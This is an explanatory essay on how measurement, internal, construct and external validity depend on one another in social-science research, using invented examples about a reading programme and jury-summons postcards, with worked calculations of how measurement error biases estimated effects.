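# How measurement, internal and external validity depend on one another

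## What are the three kinds of validity, and what would it mean for one to depend on another?

In the social and behavioural sciences, validity is the soundness of the conclusions that researchers draw from a study. Methodologists divide it into kinds according to what can go wrong. Measurement validity fails when a researcher measures the wrong thing, internal validity when the researcher mistakes a correlation for a cause, and external validity when the researcher applies a result to people for whom it does not hold. Some methodologists hold that these kinds form an order, so that a failure early on makes the later questions pointless, while others deny this. Much of the dispute depends on what "validity" and "prerequisite" mean, and the people who use these words often do not define them.

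### The definitions, and an example

A construct is what a researcher wants to study, such as reading ability. Measurement validity concerns whether a score reflects the construct the researcher takes it to measure. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), a paper on research in which AI systems classify texts and images, separates two ways for measurement to fail. The operational definition, which is the rule that turns the construct into something observable, may miss the construct, or the definition may be sound but the procedure may not carry it out. If the construct is understanding what one reads, a test on which pupils read lists of words aloud would fail in the first way, and a well-chosen test that was marked carelessly would fail in the second.

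A study has internal validity if what it varied caused the difference the researchers saw. The usual threat is confounding, where the compared groups differ in some way besides the treatment and that difference affects the outcome. A finding has external validity if it holds for other people, settings, times or versions of the treatment.

One can add interpretive validity to these, meaning that the evidence supports everything claimed in the description of a finding. This label is less standard, and *Understanding and Validity in Qualitative Research* (Maxwell, 1992) uses it differently, for one of five types of understanding in qualitative work. The closest concept to the sense used here is "interpretative rigor" in *Rigor in AI* (2025), which concerns whether researchers have appropriate evidence for their claims.

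An invented case shows how the four differ. School district A tries a new reading programme, and officials in district B are considering adopting it. They care about the share of pupils who can read adequately, which they measure by a test with a pass mark. Suppose we know, as no real official would, that the true effect on this share is 4 percentage points in A and would be 10 in B. Suppose also that the trial is large enough for chance to play no part.

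Measurement validity fails if the lessons drill the question formats that appear on the test. Pass rates in A then rise by more than 4 points, because some pupils pass who still cannot read adequately. The programme caused the rise, but officials would be wrong to call all of it a gain in reading.

Internal validity fails if the test is sound but A gave the programme to schools whose head teachers had asked for it. Those schools might well have improved anyway because their head teachers were keen, so anyone who compares them with the remaining schools may credit the programme with gains it didn't cause.

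For a failure of external validity, let A run a proper experiment with a sound test and find the 4 points that are there to find. Officials in B expect 4 points too, and turn the programme down as not worth the money. They would have got 10. (People tend to picture this failure as an exaggerated promise, but it can go the other way.)

If A's press office reports the same impeccable result as proof that "reading programmes work", that claim lacks interpretive validity. The trial covered one programme in one district, and its outcome was the share of pupils above one threshold, so it can't show whether pupils far above that threshold gained anything.

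### Validity belongs to claims

Whether district A's trial was valid depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. The same data might support "the programme raised pass rates in A" but give poor support to "the programme will add 4 points in B".

Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, a chapter of a widely cited textbook on experiments, insisted that validity is a property of inferences and never of designs. Even a randomised experiment, which assigns people to groups by chance, does not guarantee a valid conclusion about cause, since people may drop out of one group faster than the other. Trochim, in *Introduction to Validity*, extends the point to measures and samples, because strictly only propositions can be valid. Specialists in educational testing reached much the same view. Michael Kane, whose account is among the most influential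 in that field, holds that one validates a proposed interpretation and use of scores, as *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) explains. For example, a reading test may be a good guide to which pupils need help but a bad guide to which teachers deserve a bonus.

There is a wrinkle in the textbook definition, though, and it matters for everything that follows. Shadish and his co-authors define validity as the approximate truth of an inference. In the next sentence they describe a judgment of validity as a judgment about how far the evidence supports the inference. Truth and support are different things. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel complained about exactly this: Schwitzgebel (2020), in *What is "Validity" in Social Science?*, points out that a researcher can be fully justified in a conclusion that turns out to be false, "because science is hard". His own proposal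 was that "valid" should just mean "true", and that calling a test valid is shorthand for saying that the claim "this test measures what it claims to measure" is true. (In the comments under his post he drifted towards something broader, "scientifically correct".)

Measurement theorists draw a version of the same distinction. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) contrast a correspondence account of validity, which they trace to Denny Borsboom and colleagues, with Kane's argument-based account. Under the correspondence account, a measure is valid if it stands in the right relation to the construct, for instance if the construct causes the scores. Under the argument-based account, validity lies in the reasoning from the score to the conclusion. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the two as complementary, since the first concerns what exists and the second how we come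 to know it. That seems right, and it means that "this kind of validity requires that kind" is always two claims, one about truth and one about support, and a person can accept either without the other.

### The two senses of "construct validity"

One more ambiguity needs clearing away, because it has people disagreeing who in fact agree. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, lays it out. In psychological testing, construct validity is the whole case for reading scores in a certain way. It draws on the content of the test, the processes by which people answer, the way the items hang together, the correlations of the scores with other things, and the consequences of using them. In causal research, construct validity is only one kind among several, and it concerns labels: whether the cause and the effect in a study have the right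 names. (Shadish and colleagues stretch this to cover the names for the people and settings too.)

The narrow sense covers the cause, which measurement validity leaves out. Trochim, in *Internal Validity*, gives the example of a computerised tutoring programme for first-graders. Their mathematics improves because of something the researchers did, but it was the attention of the adult sitting beside each child that helped, and the software made no difference. Internal validity is intact, and nothing in the example suggests a fault in the mathematics test, but "computer programme" is the wrong label for the cause.

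The claim that construct validity comes before everything else depends on which sense of the term is meant. In the wide sense, it means that we must know what scores measure before drawing conclusions from them, which seems reasonable. If the term is used in the narrow sense, the claim is that we must label a cause correctly before asking whether there is a cause at all, which seems rather odd.

### Three senses of "prerequisite"

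In *Why a Trade-Off?*, Jiménez-Buedo and Miller (2010) collected statements that internal validity is a prerequisite of external validity. Robin Hogarth calls internal validity a necessary condition. Francesco Guala writes that problems of internal validity are "chronologically and epistemically antecedent" to problems of external validity. Shane Thye writes that if a relationship may be spurious, it is irrelevant whether the finding applies elsewhere. These writers may have had the same idea in mind, but they make different claims.

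A condition can be *needed for truth*, meaning that the claim is false without it. For example, "The programme raised pass rates in A" is false if pass rates would have risen just as much without the programme, whatever the researchers find out later.

A condition can be *needed for support*, meaning that without it the claim is unwarranted, although the claim may well be true. Suppose an official in B reads only the botched comparison, the one with the keen head teachers, and concludes that the programme would help B's pupils. The conclusion is true, because the effect in B is 10 points however badly A ran its trial, but the official has no good reason to believe it.

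A condition may also have to come first in time, meaning that somebody must investigate it earlier. The reason for this order is often money rather than logic. District A's researchers could run their experiment in the autumn and wait until the following summer to check the test, by having teachers listen to a sample of pupils read. If the test holds up, the delay does not weaken the conclusion about reading. By waiting, the researchers only risk wasting the trial if the test turns out to be poor. Guala's phrase conflates this sense with support, but a reader can accept the epistemic part of his claim without accepting the chronological part.

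### Degrees

The discussion so far treats validity as something a claim has or lacks, but Shadish and colleagues ask readers to put "approximately" or "tentatively" in front of every "true" and "valid" in their book. "Approximately" describes how close a claim is to the truth, and "tentatively" describes how sure anyone should be of it. If the true figure in A is 4 points, a researcher who reports 5 is approximately right, and one who reports 20 is not. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller list as an unsettled question whether an experiment either has internal validity or lacks it, or can have it to some degree.

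If it comes in degrees, a dependence can be a limit on confidence, and not a gate that is open or shut. The limit is strict in one situation. Where a claim *C* cannot be true unless a condition *V* holds, nobody can consistently be surer of *C* than of *V*:

P(*C*) ≤ P(*V*)

Someone who is 70 per cent sure that the programme caused the rise in pass rates can be at most 70 per cent sure that it caused the rise *and* that the rise reflects better reading. If they think there is an 80 per cent chance that the rise reflects better reading, given that the programme caused it, they should be 56 per cent sure of both (0.7 × 0.8).

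If *C* could be true without *V*, there is no such ceiling. Doubts about A's trial weaken a forecast for B only to the extent that the forecast relies on that trial, and officials may have other evidence, such as earlier trials in districts much like theirs. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the general pattern for test scores and benchmarks. A measurement and some assumptions together imply a conclusion, and any uncertainty about the assumptions carries over to the conclusion. In practice, a dependence of support usually reduces confidence in a conclusion and seldom prevents anyone from drawing it.

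### Four kinds of claim

The kinds of validity a researcher needs depend on the claim they want to make. The table lists four kinds of claim that researchers in district A might make from their data.

| Kind of claim | In the reading example | What has to be sound for the data to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A larger share of A's pupils read adequately this June than last June | Measurement; external validity too, if only some of the pupils sat the test |
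| Causal claim about measured variables | What district A did raised the pass rate on this test, in these schools, this year | Internal validity |
| Causal claim about constructs | The reading programme improved reading in A | Internal validity, and the right names for cause and effect |
| Claim about a new setting | The programme would improve reading in B | All of these, and external validity |

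Descriptive claims are easy to overlook because so much of the literature is about experiments. W. W. Norton's *Interrogating the Three Claims Using the Four Big Validities*, a psychology textbook chapter, tells students to judge a claim about how common something is by its construct validity, its external validity and possibly its statistical validity. It leaves out internal validity because such a claim is not about cause and effect.

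Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel's *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference* (2025) is mainly about the difference between the two causal claims in the table. They write a general causal claim as "α causes β in γ", where α is the cause, β the effect and γ the conditions under which α produces β. Such a claim can be false in four ways: the cause may not be α, the effect may not be β, the conditions may not be γ, or the relation may not be causal. Internal validity protects only against the last. Researchers always manipulate a bundle of active and inert ingredients, and they may record the outcome of interest or something similar to it. A flawless experiment therefore shows only that whatever they did, at that time and place, affected whatever they measured.

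*Three Faces of Validity* (Schwitzgebel, 2021) gives the example of an experiment in which 400 students in one dormitory are randomly assigned to drink either dark roast or decaf at 7 p.m., without knowing which. Motion sensors are 20 per cent more active at night among those who drank the dark roast. The experimenters want to conclude that caffeine after dinner disrupts students' sleep. To do so, they must show that caffeine caused the difference, since the two coffees also differed slightly in tannins; that the movement was disturbed sleep and not harmless twitching; and that the dormitory was not unusual, for example because a recent earthquake had left the students on edge.

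Because different kinds of claim have different requirements, a modest claim often survives when an ambitious one fails. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments on how access to AI changes what people can do, describes which claims remain. If the outcome measure is a poor proxy for skill, researchers may still report that scores went up with AI, but not that people became more capable. If the comparison is confounded, they may still describe what happened, but not what AI access caused. Most failures of interpretive validity occur when researchers don't fall back on the weaker claim, and instead use evidence for one row of the table to support a claim from a row further down. Esterling and colleagues find an example in a well-known voting study. The researchers posted cards threatening to reveal people's voting record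 to their neighbours, and wrote that the result demonstrated the importance of "social pressure". The experiment tested the effect of the postcards. Social pressure may be the reason for that effect, but randomisation could not establish this.

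## Which kind of validity has been said to come first?

Methodologists have given at least five answers. Some put internal validity first, some put measurement first, and some put relevance to the people a decision will affect first. Trochim arranges four kinds of validity as a staircase, and Esterling and colleagues deny that there is any order. Most of these methodologists had a particular kind of work in mind, such as trying out teaching methods, designing tests or evaluating social programmes, which explains much of the disagreement.

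### Internal validity first

The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the distinction between internal and external validity in 1957. Of the two, he called internal validity "the prior and indispensable consideration", a line that Esterling and colleagues quote.

Campbell and Stanley (1963) turned this into a slogan in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, where they called internal validity the "basic minimum" for interpreting any experiment, the *sine qua non*. They were writing for a handbook of research on teaching, a field that had taken up experiments with enthusiasm in the 1920s and then lost faith in them. Campbell and Stanley still saw experiments as the only means of settling disputes about educational practice, and of introducing improvements without the risk that schools would drop old wisdom for inferior novelties.

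An experiment can do neither if nobody can tell whether the new method made a difference. Suppose a class is taught by a new method from September to June and reads better at the end. The pupils are also nine months older, they have taken the test before, and some of the weakest may have left. Campbell and Stanley listed eight kinds of rival explanation, including these three, and any of them might account for the improvement even if the method did nothing.

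The slogan was more one-sided than the passage it came from. There, Campbell and Stanley also describe designs strong in both kinds of validity as the ideal, and generalisation to applied settings as the aim of research on teaching. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) complain that readers almost always overlook this. They also quote Cook and Campbell's 1979 admission that the primacy of internal validity is partly circular. Experiments exist to test causal hypotheses, so in a book about experiments, whatever protects causal hypotheses is bound to come first. By 2002 they held that internal validity has a special but not inviolate place in research on causes, and is not the *sine qua non* of research in general.

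Shadish and colleagues report Campbell's recollection that the emphasis on randomised experiments in the 1950s had led students to believe randomisation took care of every threat to validity, and that he came up with external validity to draw attention to the threats that remained. Yet because of the slogan, a generation of field experimenters gave priority to internal validity.

With the qualifications restored, this position is hard to dispute. If someone runs an experiment to find out whether a method made a difference and still can't tell, the experiment gives them no evidence on that question. Internal validity is therefore necessary for the experiment to support a conclusion about the method, though other evidence could still support that conclusion. Internal validity doesn't determine how important the question is.

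### Four kinds on a staircase

In 1979 Cook and Campbell expanded the two kinds into four. They added statistical conclusion validity, which concerns whether treatment and outcome vary together at all, and construct validity, which concerns the names for them. Trochim presents the four as a staircase, and his example is a website that serves as a virtual classroom. One asks whether, in this study, use of the site goes with knowledge of the course material. If it does, one asks whether the relationship is causal. If it is, one asks whether the site and the test reflected what the researchers meant by a virtual classroom and by understanding, and after that, whether the effect would occur with other people, places or times. According to Trochim, each question presupposes a yes to the one before. (He confines the scheme to causal questions.)

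This is partly right. "The virtual classroom improves understanding" is a stronger claim than "using this site raised scores on this test", which is stronger than "users of this site had higher scores". Anyone who defends the strongest claim based on this study has to defend the other two as well. But the presupposition is supposed to hold between the questions rather than the claims, and researchers can sensibly ask the later questions even when the answer to an earlier one is no.

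Suppose district A had given its reading programme to its weakest schools, where 60 per cent of pupils would have passed without it, against 64 per cent elsewhere. The programme adds 4 points, so both groups end up at 64 per cent, and the data show no relationship between the programme and the pass rate. It would be wrong to conclude that the programme had no effect, and the mistake would be one of internal validity. In the passage that Shadish and colleagues quote, Cook and Campbell say that internal validity also covers the inference from no relationship to no cause.

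Questions about constructs can also follow a negative result. Shadish and colleagues mention studies of drunk drivers in which jail sentences did not reduce reoffending compared with milder penalties such as fines. Researchers then began to wonder whether offenders experience jail as the more severe penalty. They were questioning whether the studies should be described as comparing a severe treatment with a less severe one, and did not dispute the finding of no effect.

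A researcher can mislabel what she studied and still learn how widely an effect holds. If she runs the same trial in two sets of hospitals, she will know whether the effect appeared in both, even if she calls one set "private hospitals" when it contained only non-profit ones.

Shadish and colleagues ask their four questions in the same order as Trochim, but add that researchers often draw the inferences independently. The staircase fits a study in which the answer to all four questions is yes.

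### Measurement first

People who design psychological tests start instead with what a score means. An employer who turns down an applicant because of a low score is relying on that meaning and has not run an experiment. *A Critical Assessment of Our Assumptions*, a later chapter of the 2002 textbook, recounts how this focus came about. Publishers hoped to profit from tests and employers hoped to select better staff with them, so the American Psychological Association appointed a committee under the psychologist Lee Cronbach to work out what distinguished better tests from worse ones. The committee issued standards in 1954, and its work also led to a classic article on construct validity by Cronbach and Paul Meehl the following year. Later versions of the standards figured in Supreme Court cases about the alleged misuse of tests.

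Lin sums up this tradition's view by saying that the question of what scores signify "precedes all others" and that, without valid measurement, any later analysis only quantifies noise. Lin writes about psychological research on language models. Researchers in that field put moral dilemmas to GPT models and reported that the models seemed to value saving more lives. When Oh and Demberg, in a 2025 study that Lin describes, changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the preferences reversed. In another study, models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. If answers change with the option labels, it is hard to see how anyone could test whether a new scenario affects a model's moral reasoning.

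Noise is arguably the milder problem, because a noisy test gives different results each time and researchers will notice if they repeat it. But if district A's lessons drill the question formats on the test, the test may give the same inflated result year after year.

Yet Lin also calls the four kinds of validity that matter in causal research "parallel, not hierarchical". An experiment can show that a manipulation caused a change even if the effect does not generalise or the manipulation doesn't represent the theoretical variable. But Lin warns that when researchers use a model's output both as a measurement and as the outcome of an experiment, weak measurement undermines everything that relies on it. Measurement validity also depends on the design. If the design is confounded, apparent evidence about a construct may reflect the wording of the prompts or the version of the model.

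These statements are compatible as long as one keeps track of which claim is at risk. Suppose an experimenter varies the scenario at random, always labels the options "(A)" and "(B)", and runs each version thousands of times. If the answers differ between versions, the scenario caused the difference. But the experimenter can't call this a change in moral preference, because the difference might vanish or reverse with other labels. The measurement failure therefore leaves the claim about moral reasoning unsupported, but doesn't affect the claim about outputs in this format.

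Lin's dual-validity framework, which combines the testing and causal traditions, requires more evidence for more ambitious claims. Researchers who use a model to classify texts mainly need to show that it is accurate and that its classifications hold up when the prompt is reworded. Those who say that a model simulates human respondents must also show that it reproduces human patterns of response. Those who hope to learn about human thought from the model need evidence about the processes inside it. Bolder claims must also meet the requirements of weaker ones, so the framework orders claims rather than kinds of validity.

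### Cronbach's objection

By 1982 Cronbach was writing about how to evaluate educational and social programmes, and he disputed the priority of internal validity, which he called "trivial, past-tense, and local". An internally valid result describes what one programme did to one group on one occasion, but officials want to know what will happen next, usually somewhere else. Shadish and colleagues report that Cronbach considered external validity more important for this reason. He held that timely, representative studies could support reasonable causal inferences even if they were less rigorous or were not experiments at all. He compared methods to radios, which can have high bandwidth or high fidelity. A survey may answer many questions roughly, while an experiment may answer one or two accurately. Campbell and Robert Boruch had taken the opposite view in 1975, arguing that researchers who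 don't use experiments leave many threats to a causal inference unexamined, or rule them out by fiat.

The officials in district B might well side with Cronbach. A flawless trial in A gives an effect of 4 points, which is 6 less than the 10 they would get in B. Suppose a few of B's schools have already tried the programme, and a rough comparison with the rest overstates its effect by 3 points because the head teachers who volunteered were keen. The officials would then estimate 13 points, which is only 3 too many. The rough local study is more accurate than the trial as long as its bias stays under 6 points. But the officials know neither how biased it is nor how much the two districts differ, and Campbell could fairly reply that a randomised trial removes the first unknown.

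Cronbach had a good argument about which question matters most to someone making a decision, and about how much rigour they need, but neither point makes external validity a precondition of internal validity. Jiménez-Buedo and Russo (2021), in *Experimental practices and objectivity in the social sciences*, report a related complaint that Julian Reiss made in 2019. He objected that discussions of external validity dwell on the setting of the study and neglect knowledge of the place where someone wants to apply the result.

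In 1986 Campbell proposed renaming internal validity "local molar causal validity". Shadish and colleagues say that he wanted to reduce misunderstandings, such as Cronbach's treatment of internal validity as a matter of reproducibility. They explain that "causal" restricts the term to inferences about causes, "local" limits the conclusion to the people, treatments, outcomes, times and settings in the study, and "molar" means that the experiment tests a whole package. For example, people who receive psychotherapy get the framed degrees on the wall and the payment arrangements as well as the conversation.

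The name never caught on, and even the textbook avoids it as too cumbersome. Still, using it means conceding much of what Cronbach had said, since it makes internal validity local by definition. The remaining dispute is over whether internal validity is "trivial", as he called it. A district deciding whether to keep paying for a programme in the same schools may find a local result very useful, although it still has to assume that next year will resemble this one.

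### How four kinds became two

Cronbach described any study by its units (usually people), treatments, observations and settings, and he distinguished three domains, which Jiménez-Buedo and Russo illustrate with a tutoring programme. The first, "utos", consists of the particular pupils, tutoring sessions, tests and schools in the study. The second, "UTOS", covers the question the researchers are asking, which is whether tutoring by volunteer parents helps pupils from disadvantaged backgrounds. The third, "\*UTOS", covers other questions on which the findings may bear, such as whether the same tutoring would help in well-off communities.

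Internal validity is about the first domain only. Construct validity is about the step from the first domain to the second, and external validity is about the step from the first to the third. Both steps go beyond the data, so construct validity is not clearly "inside" or "outside" the study.

Campbell and his collaborators adopted this scheme partly to stop readers from collapsing four kinds of validity into two, but as the vocabulary spread from psychology and education to epidemiology, policy-making and philosophy, people kept "internal" and "external" and largely dropped the other two. Even textbooks that keep all four may sort them into two pairs. Dannels (2018), for instance, considers statistical conclusion validity together with internal validity, and calls construct validity a companion to external validity.

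When validity is divided only into internal and external, researchers can easily forget to ask whether they have named the cause correctly. Jiménez-Buedo and Russo argue that this encourages an assumption they call "one experiment, one inference", that each experiment supports a single conclusion. But researchers with different background assumptions may legitimately draw different conclusions from the same experiment. Using only two kinds also changes what "internal validity first" means. Campbell meant detecting that a messy intervention had some effect. People who use the two-part version tend to mean that the experiment has isolated a well-defined cause, which is a much more demanding first step.

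Even Campbell and his co-authors changed which kind of validity some threats belong to. If the teachers whom district A left out of its programme work harder to prove that they can do as well without it, the gap in pass rates may shrink. Cook and Campbell counted this "compensatory rivalry" as a threat to internal validity in 1979, but the 2002 textbook lists it under construct validity. Shadish and colleagues explain that the rivalry occurs only because of the treatment, and so belongs in the description of what the experiment compared. Jiménez-Buedo and Russo say it was first listed under external validity, which doesn't match Shadish and colleagues' account. A researcher who always checked internal validity first would have to deal with rivalry at once under the old list, but could leave it for later under the new one.

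### No order at all

Esterling and colleagues conclude from the logic of causal claims that none of the validities has priority. They are addressing social scientists who try to deduce causal effects from data and stated assumptions. Their example is an invented research team, the Gold Standard Lab, which wants to increase turnout for jury service. In Riverside County, California, the court sends postcards to recently summoned residents. Half, chosen at random, get an ordinary reminder, and the rest get a warning that failure to appear could mean a fine or prison. Turnout is 10 per cent higher in the group that gets the warning. The lab recommends the warning to courts and publishes the finding that "enforcement messages cause juror turnout". It then repeats the trial in Orange County, which is richer, finds no effect, and infers that affluence suppresses the effect of the message.

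The finding fits the form "α causes β in γ", with the threat as α, turnout as β and γ left unstated, but it may still be false. The warning card had a longer text, so perhaps its length, rather than the threat, affected turnout. Perhaps the warnings happened to go mostly to people who were already planning to come. The court may have counted excused absences as successes. Or the effect may exist only in certain communities.

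A perfect trial would exclude only the second of these. To show why, Esterling and colleagues use Latin capitals for what the researchers manipulated and recorded, and Greek letters for what they want to talk about. Each capital stands for a bundle:

*A* = α and θ_α

*B* = β or θ_β

*C* = γ and θ_γ

The θs are the parts that do nothing or that the researchers don't care about. The treatment *A* is the threat together with inert features such as sentence length and the amount of ink. Clerks record the outcome *B* if a juror turns up, or if something else happens that they file in the same way, such as a valid request to be excused. The setting *C* combines conditions that matter, perhaps a lack of affluence, with others that don't. With E for the average over the population that the lab sampled, randomisation supports a conclusion about the capitals:

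E[*B*(*A* = 1, *C*)] − E[*B*(*A* = 0, *C*)]

The lab, however, published a claim about the Greek letters:

E[β(α = 1, γ)] − E[β(α = 0, γ)]

To get from the first expression to the second, the lab has to assume that α is the active part of *A*, that *B* tracks β, and that γ correctly describes the conditions that matter. Randomisation doesn't justify any of these assumptions. For example, everyone who got the threat also got the longer text, so the trial can't separate their effects.

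The two expressions can differ widely. Suppose that of every 1,000 people who get the reminder, 400 turn up and 50 send a valid excuse, while of every 1,000 who get the warning, 420 turn up and 130 send an excuse. If the clerks count excuses as successes, they record 450 successes for the reminder and 550 for the warning. The warning caused that rise of 10 percentage points in recorded successes, but it raised turnout by only 2 points.

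The lab could test whether it has named the cause correctly by running another experiment with four kinds of card, long and short, each with and without the threat. Esterling and colleagues would say there was weak construct validity if the threat made a difference at either length, and strong construct validity if, in addition, length made no difference among cards with the same threat. An internally valid experiment would then supply evidence for construct validity, but it wouldn't settle the question, because the threatening sentence itself combines tone, authority and content.

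They also redefine external validity, which usually means how widely a finding holds. Under their definition, a claim has external validity if it correctly specifies the conditions under which the effect occurs, however narrow these are. After the Orange County result, the lab could therefore restore its claim's external validity by correctly restricting the claim to less affluent places. They say that researchers who instead call their effects merely "local" have retreated to the "historicist's refuge" and should avoid all language that suggests a generalisation.

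This definition almost immediately implies that a claim of the form "α causes β in γ" needs all three validities. The point is sound, and it is a fair criticism of researchers who establish a claim about the capitals but publish one about the Greek letters. But the three validities rank equally here because of the kind of claim chosen, much as internal validity came first in Cook and Campbell's book because the book was about experiments.

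Internal validity still has one kind of priority, because a lab can know that a cause occurred without knowing what it was, but not the reverse. After the first trial, the lab knows that something about the warning card raised the recorded figure, but not what. Nobody could know that the threat of a fine brought people in without knowing that something did. Esterling and colleagues find it unclear how knowing that an unconfounded cause occurred must come before knowing what the cause was. It needn't come before, since the four cards might settle both at once. They would answer that even the modest claim about the warning card needs labels for the two cards, and so assumes construct validity. That is true, but a label like "the card with this text" is hard to get wrong.

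The lab's remark about affluence supports the same conclusion. The lab did not assign affluence to counties at random, and Orange County differs from Riverside in other ways, such as being on the coast. To specify γ correctly, the lab has to know that affluence made the difference, another causal claim that is equally open to confounding. Esterling and colleagues acknowledge that studies of such conditions also need internal validity.

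Their argument also doesn't settle what to investigate first. The order in which people establish premises doesn't change whether they support the conclusion, but it can change the cost, because one failed check can make the next unnecessary. Suppose the lab has not yet gone to Orange County, and will drop its claim if either an audit of the clerks' records or the second trial goes badly. The audit costs $2,000 and has a 30 per cent chance of going badly. The trial costs $50,000 and has a 50 per cent chance of going badly, whatever the audit finds. The lab can expect to spend $37,000 (2,000 + 0.7 × 50,000) if it starts with the audit and $51,000 (50,000 + 0.5 × 2,000) if it starts with the trial.

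The audit should come first here, although it is less likely to turn up a fatal problem. With other prices and probabilities the order could change, so no kind of validity earns a permanent place at the front. One practical consideration does favour early attention to internal validity: the lab can audit its records after the trial, but it can't randomise postcards that it has already sent. (It can't recover an outcome that nobody recorded, either.)

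Advocates of measurement first have a separate reason to be dissatisfied. Esterling and colleagues assume that researchers measure *A*, *B* and *C* without error. This is odd for *C*, because they also remark that researchers typically describe the setting without measuring it. For *B*, they allow for clerks who count an excuse as an appearance, but they acknowledge leaving out cases where the outcome occurs and nobody records it. Such cases can make a treatment appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose that half the people in each group turn up, but the clerk handling the reminder group fails to record a tenth of the appearances, while the clerk handling the warning group records them all. The records would show turnout of 45 per cent in the reminder group and 50 per cent in the warning group, so the warning would appear to have raised turnout by 5 points, even though the lab randomised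 properly and the warning brought in nobody extra.

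## Does a causal claim require valid measurement?

If district A's programme teaches children to read, it does so whether or not the district has a decent test, so the truth of a claim about reading never depends on valid measurement. Bad measurement weakens the support for the claim, and how much depends on which variable the researchers mismeasured. The same random error can be harmless in an outcome but seriously bias the estimated effect when it is in a confounder.

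### Errors in the outcome

Suppose the outcome is a reading score in points, and the test is noisy because some pupils slept badly and others guessed well. As long as the noise averages zero in both groups, it doesn't bias a comparison of their mean scores. Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, set out the conditions. They write each person's score as

Y = λη + ε

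Here η is the pupil's true reading ability, which is "latent" because nobody observes it directly. The factor λ converts ability into the units of the test, and ε is the error. The difference in mean scores gives the average effect on ability, in those units, if λ is not zero, the researchers assign the programme at random, the programme does not affect the errors, and the errors are unrelated to ability. (One pupil's lessons must also not affect another pupil's reading.)

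Noise does reduce precision. If the variance of true ability within each group is 100 and the test adds an error variance of 100, researchers need twice as many pupils to estimate the effect as precisely as they could with a perfect test. They could also test each pupil four times and average the scores. If the errors are independent, this would cut the total variance from 200 to 125, which would improve precision as much as adding 60 per cent more pupils. Fu and Green think researchers underrate repeated testing.

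Researchers often express effects in standard deviations, and noise distorts these too. A gain of 3 points is 0.30 standard deviations on the perfect test but 0.21 on the noisy one. Gilbert, in *How Measurement Affects Causal Inference*, found that standardised effects based on sum scores or factor scores are smaller than those from models that allow for measurement error. Fu and Green warn that two studies can appear to disagree for this reason alone, so a reader might mistake a difference between two tests for a failure of external validity.

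A yes-or-no outcome behaves differently. A pupil who can read adequately can only be misclassified as one who can't, and the reverse holds for a pupil who can't, so random mistakes pull the two groups' rates together. The size of the distortion depends on the test's sensitivity, which is the share of adequate readers who pass, and its specificity, which is the share of inadequate readers who fail:

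observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

If both groups have the same sensitivity and specificity, subtracting one group's observed rate from the other's gives

observed difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In district A, 44 per cent of pupils can read adequately with the programme and 40 per cent without it. If the test has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the pass rates are 40.8 and 38 per cent. The factor is 0.7, so the measured effect is 2.8 points instead of 4. A test no better than chance would have a factor of zero, and a test with a negative factor would make a helpful programme look harmful.

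Now suppose the programme teaches test tricks but has no effect on reading. The tricks raise the pass rate among treated pupils who can't read adequately from 10 to 20 per cent, so specificity falls to 0.8, but only in the treated group. In the last row of the table, the programme still teaches the tricks but also harms reading.

| Case | Adequate readers, with and without the programme | Pass rates, with and without the programme | Apparent effect |
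|---|---|---|---|
| Real gain, same errors in both groups | 44% and 40% | 40.8% and 38% | +2.8 points |
| No effect on reading, test tricks | 40% and 40% | 44% and 38% | +6 points |
| Harm to reading, test tricks | 30% and 40% | 38% and 38% | None |

The useless programme appears to do more good than the useful one. Randomisation can't prevent this, because it makes the groups alike before the lessons start but doesn't stop the lessons from changing how the test works. The causal claim about the test score is still true, but the claim about reading is false, and a larger trial would only make the researchers more confident in the 6-point effect on the score.

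Fu and Green credit Stoetzer, Zhou and Steenbergen (2024), in *Causal Inference with Latent Outcomes*, with pointing out that a trial of this kind relies on an exclusion restriction, the assumption that the treatment doesn't affect the measurement errors. *Causal Parameter Moderation* (2026) treats violations as something to model, since a treatment can change the properties of individual test questions as well as the ability they measure. *Measurement bias* (2020) disputes the old maxim that misclassification biases effects towards zero, which researchers sometimes use to argue that the true effect must be at least as large as the one they found. The second row of the table shows why researchers shouldn't rely on the maxim without checking that the errors are the same in both groups.

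Researchers can detect test tricks by adding other measures. Suppose teachers also listen to pupils read and score them, and parents rate their children's reading. From how the three measures vary together, the researchers work out that a change in ability that raises the test score by 1 point should raise the teachers' score by half a point. If the programme adds 6 points to the test score, it should then add 3 to the teachers' score. If it adds nothing to the teachers' score, at least one assumption is wrong, and test tricks are an obvious possible explanation. Fu and Green recommend making such comparisons and collecting varied measures, because measures that share a flaw can give consistent but wrong results.

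Cut-offs make outcomes especially sensitive to the choice of instrument. In *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures*, Tekwe, Oladuti and colleagues (2026) examined data from 45 people who wore two brands of glucose sensor at the same time. One sensor showed 17 of them spending more than 4 per cent of the time below 70 mg/dL, a level of low blood sugar that doctors consider clinically important, while the other showed none. If the treated patients in a trial wore one brand and the untreated patients the other, a drug with no effect could appear to change the proportion of patients over the 4 per cent line by 38 percentage points. Giving everyone the same brand would remove this bias, but the choice of brand would still matter. A trial that used only the second sensor could not have shown a drug bringing any of these 45 people back under the line, because that sensor showed nobody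 over it.

### Errors in the treatment

Researchers who run a trial normally know which pupils received the programme, but outside trials they may have to ask. Suppose they survey schools, and that schools with the programme differ from the others in no other relevant way. Some answers are wrong: 10 per cent of the schools that report using the programme don't use it, and 30 per cent of those that report not using it do, perhaps because a teacher borrowed the materials. If 44 per cent of pupils read adequately with the programme and 40 per cent without it, the rates will be 43.6 per cent in schools that report using it and 41.2 per cent in the rest. The measured gap is then 2.4 percentage points, although the true effect is 4. This assumes that the wrong answers are unrelated to results. If successful schools were more likely to say they had used the programme, the gap could exceed 4 points.

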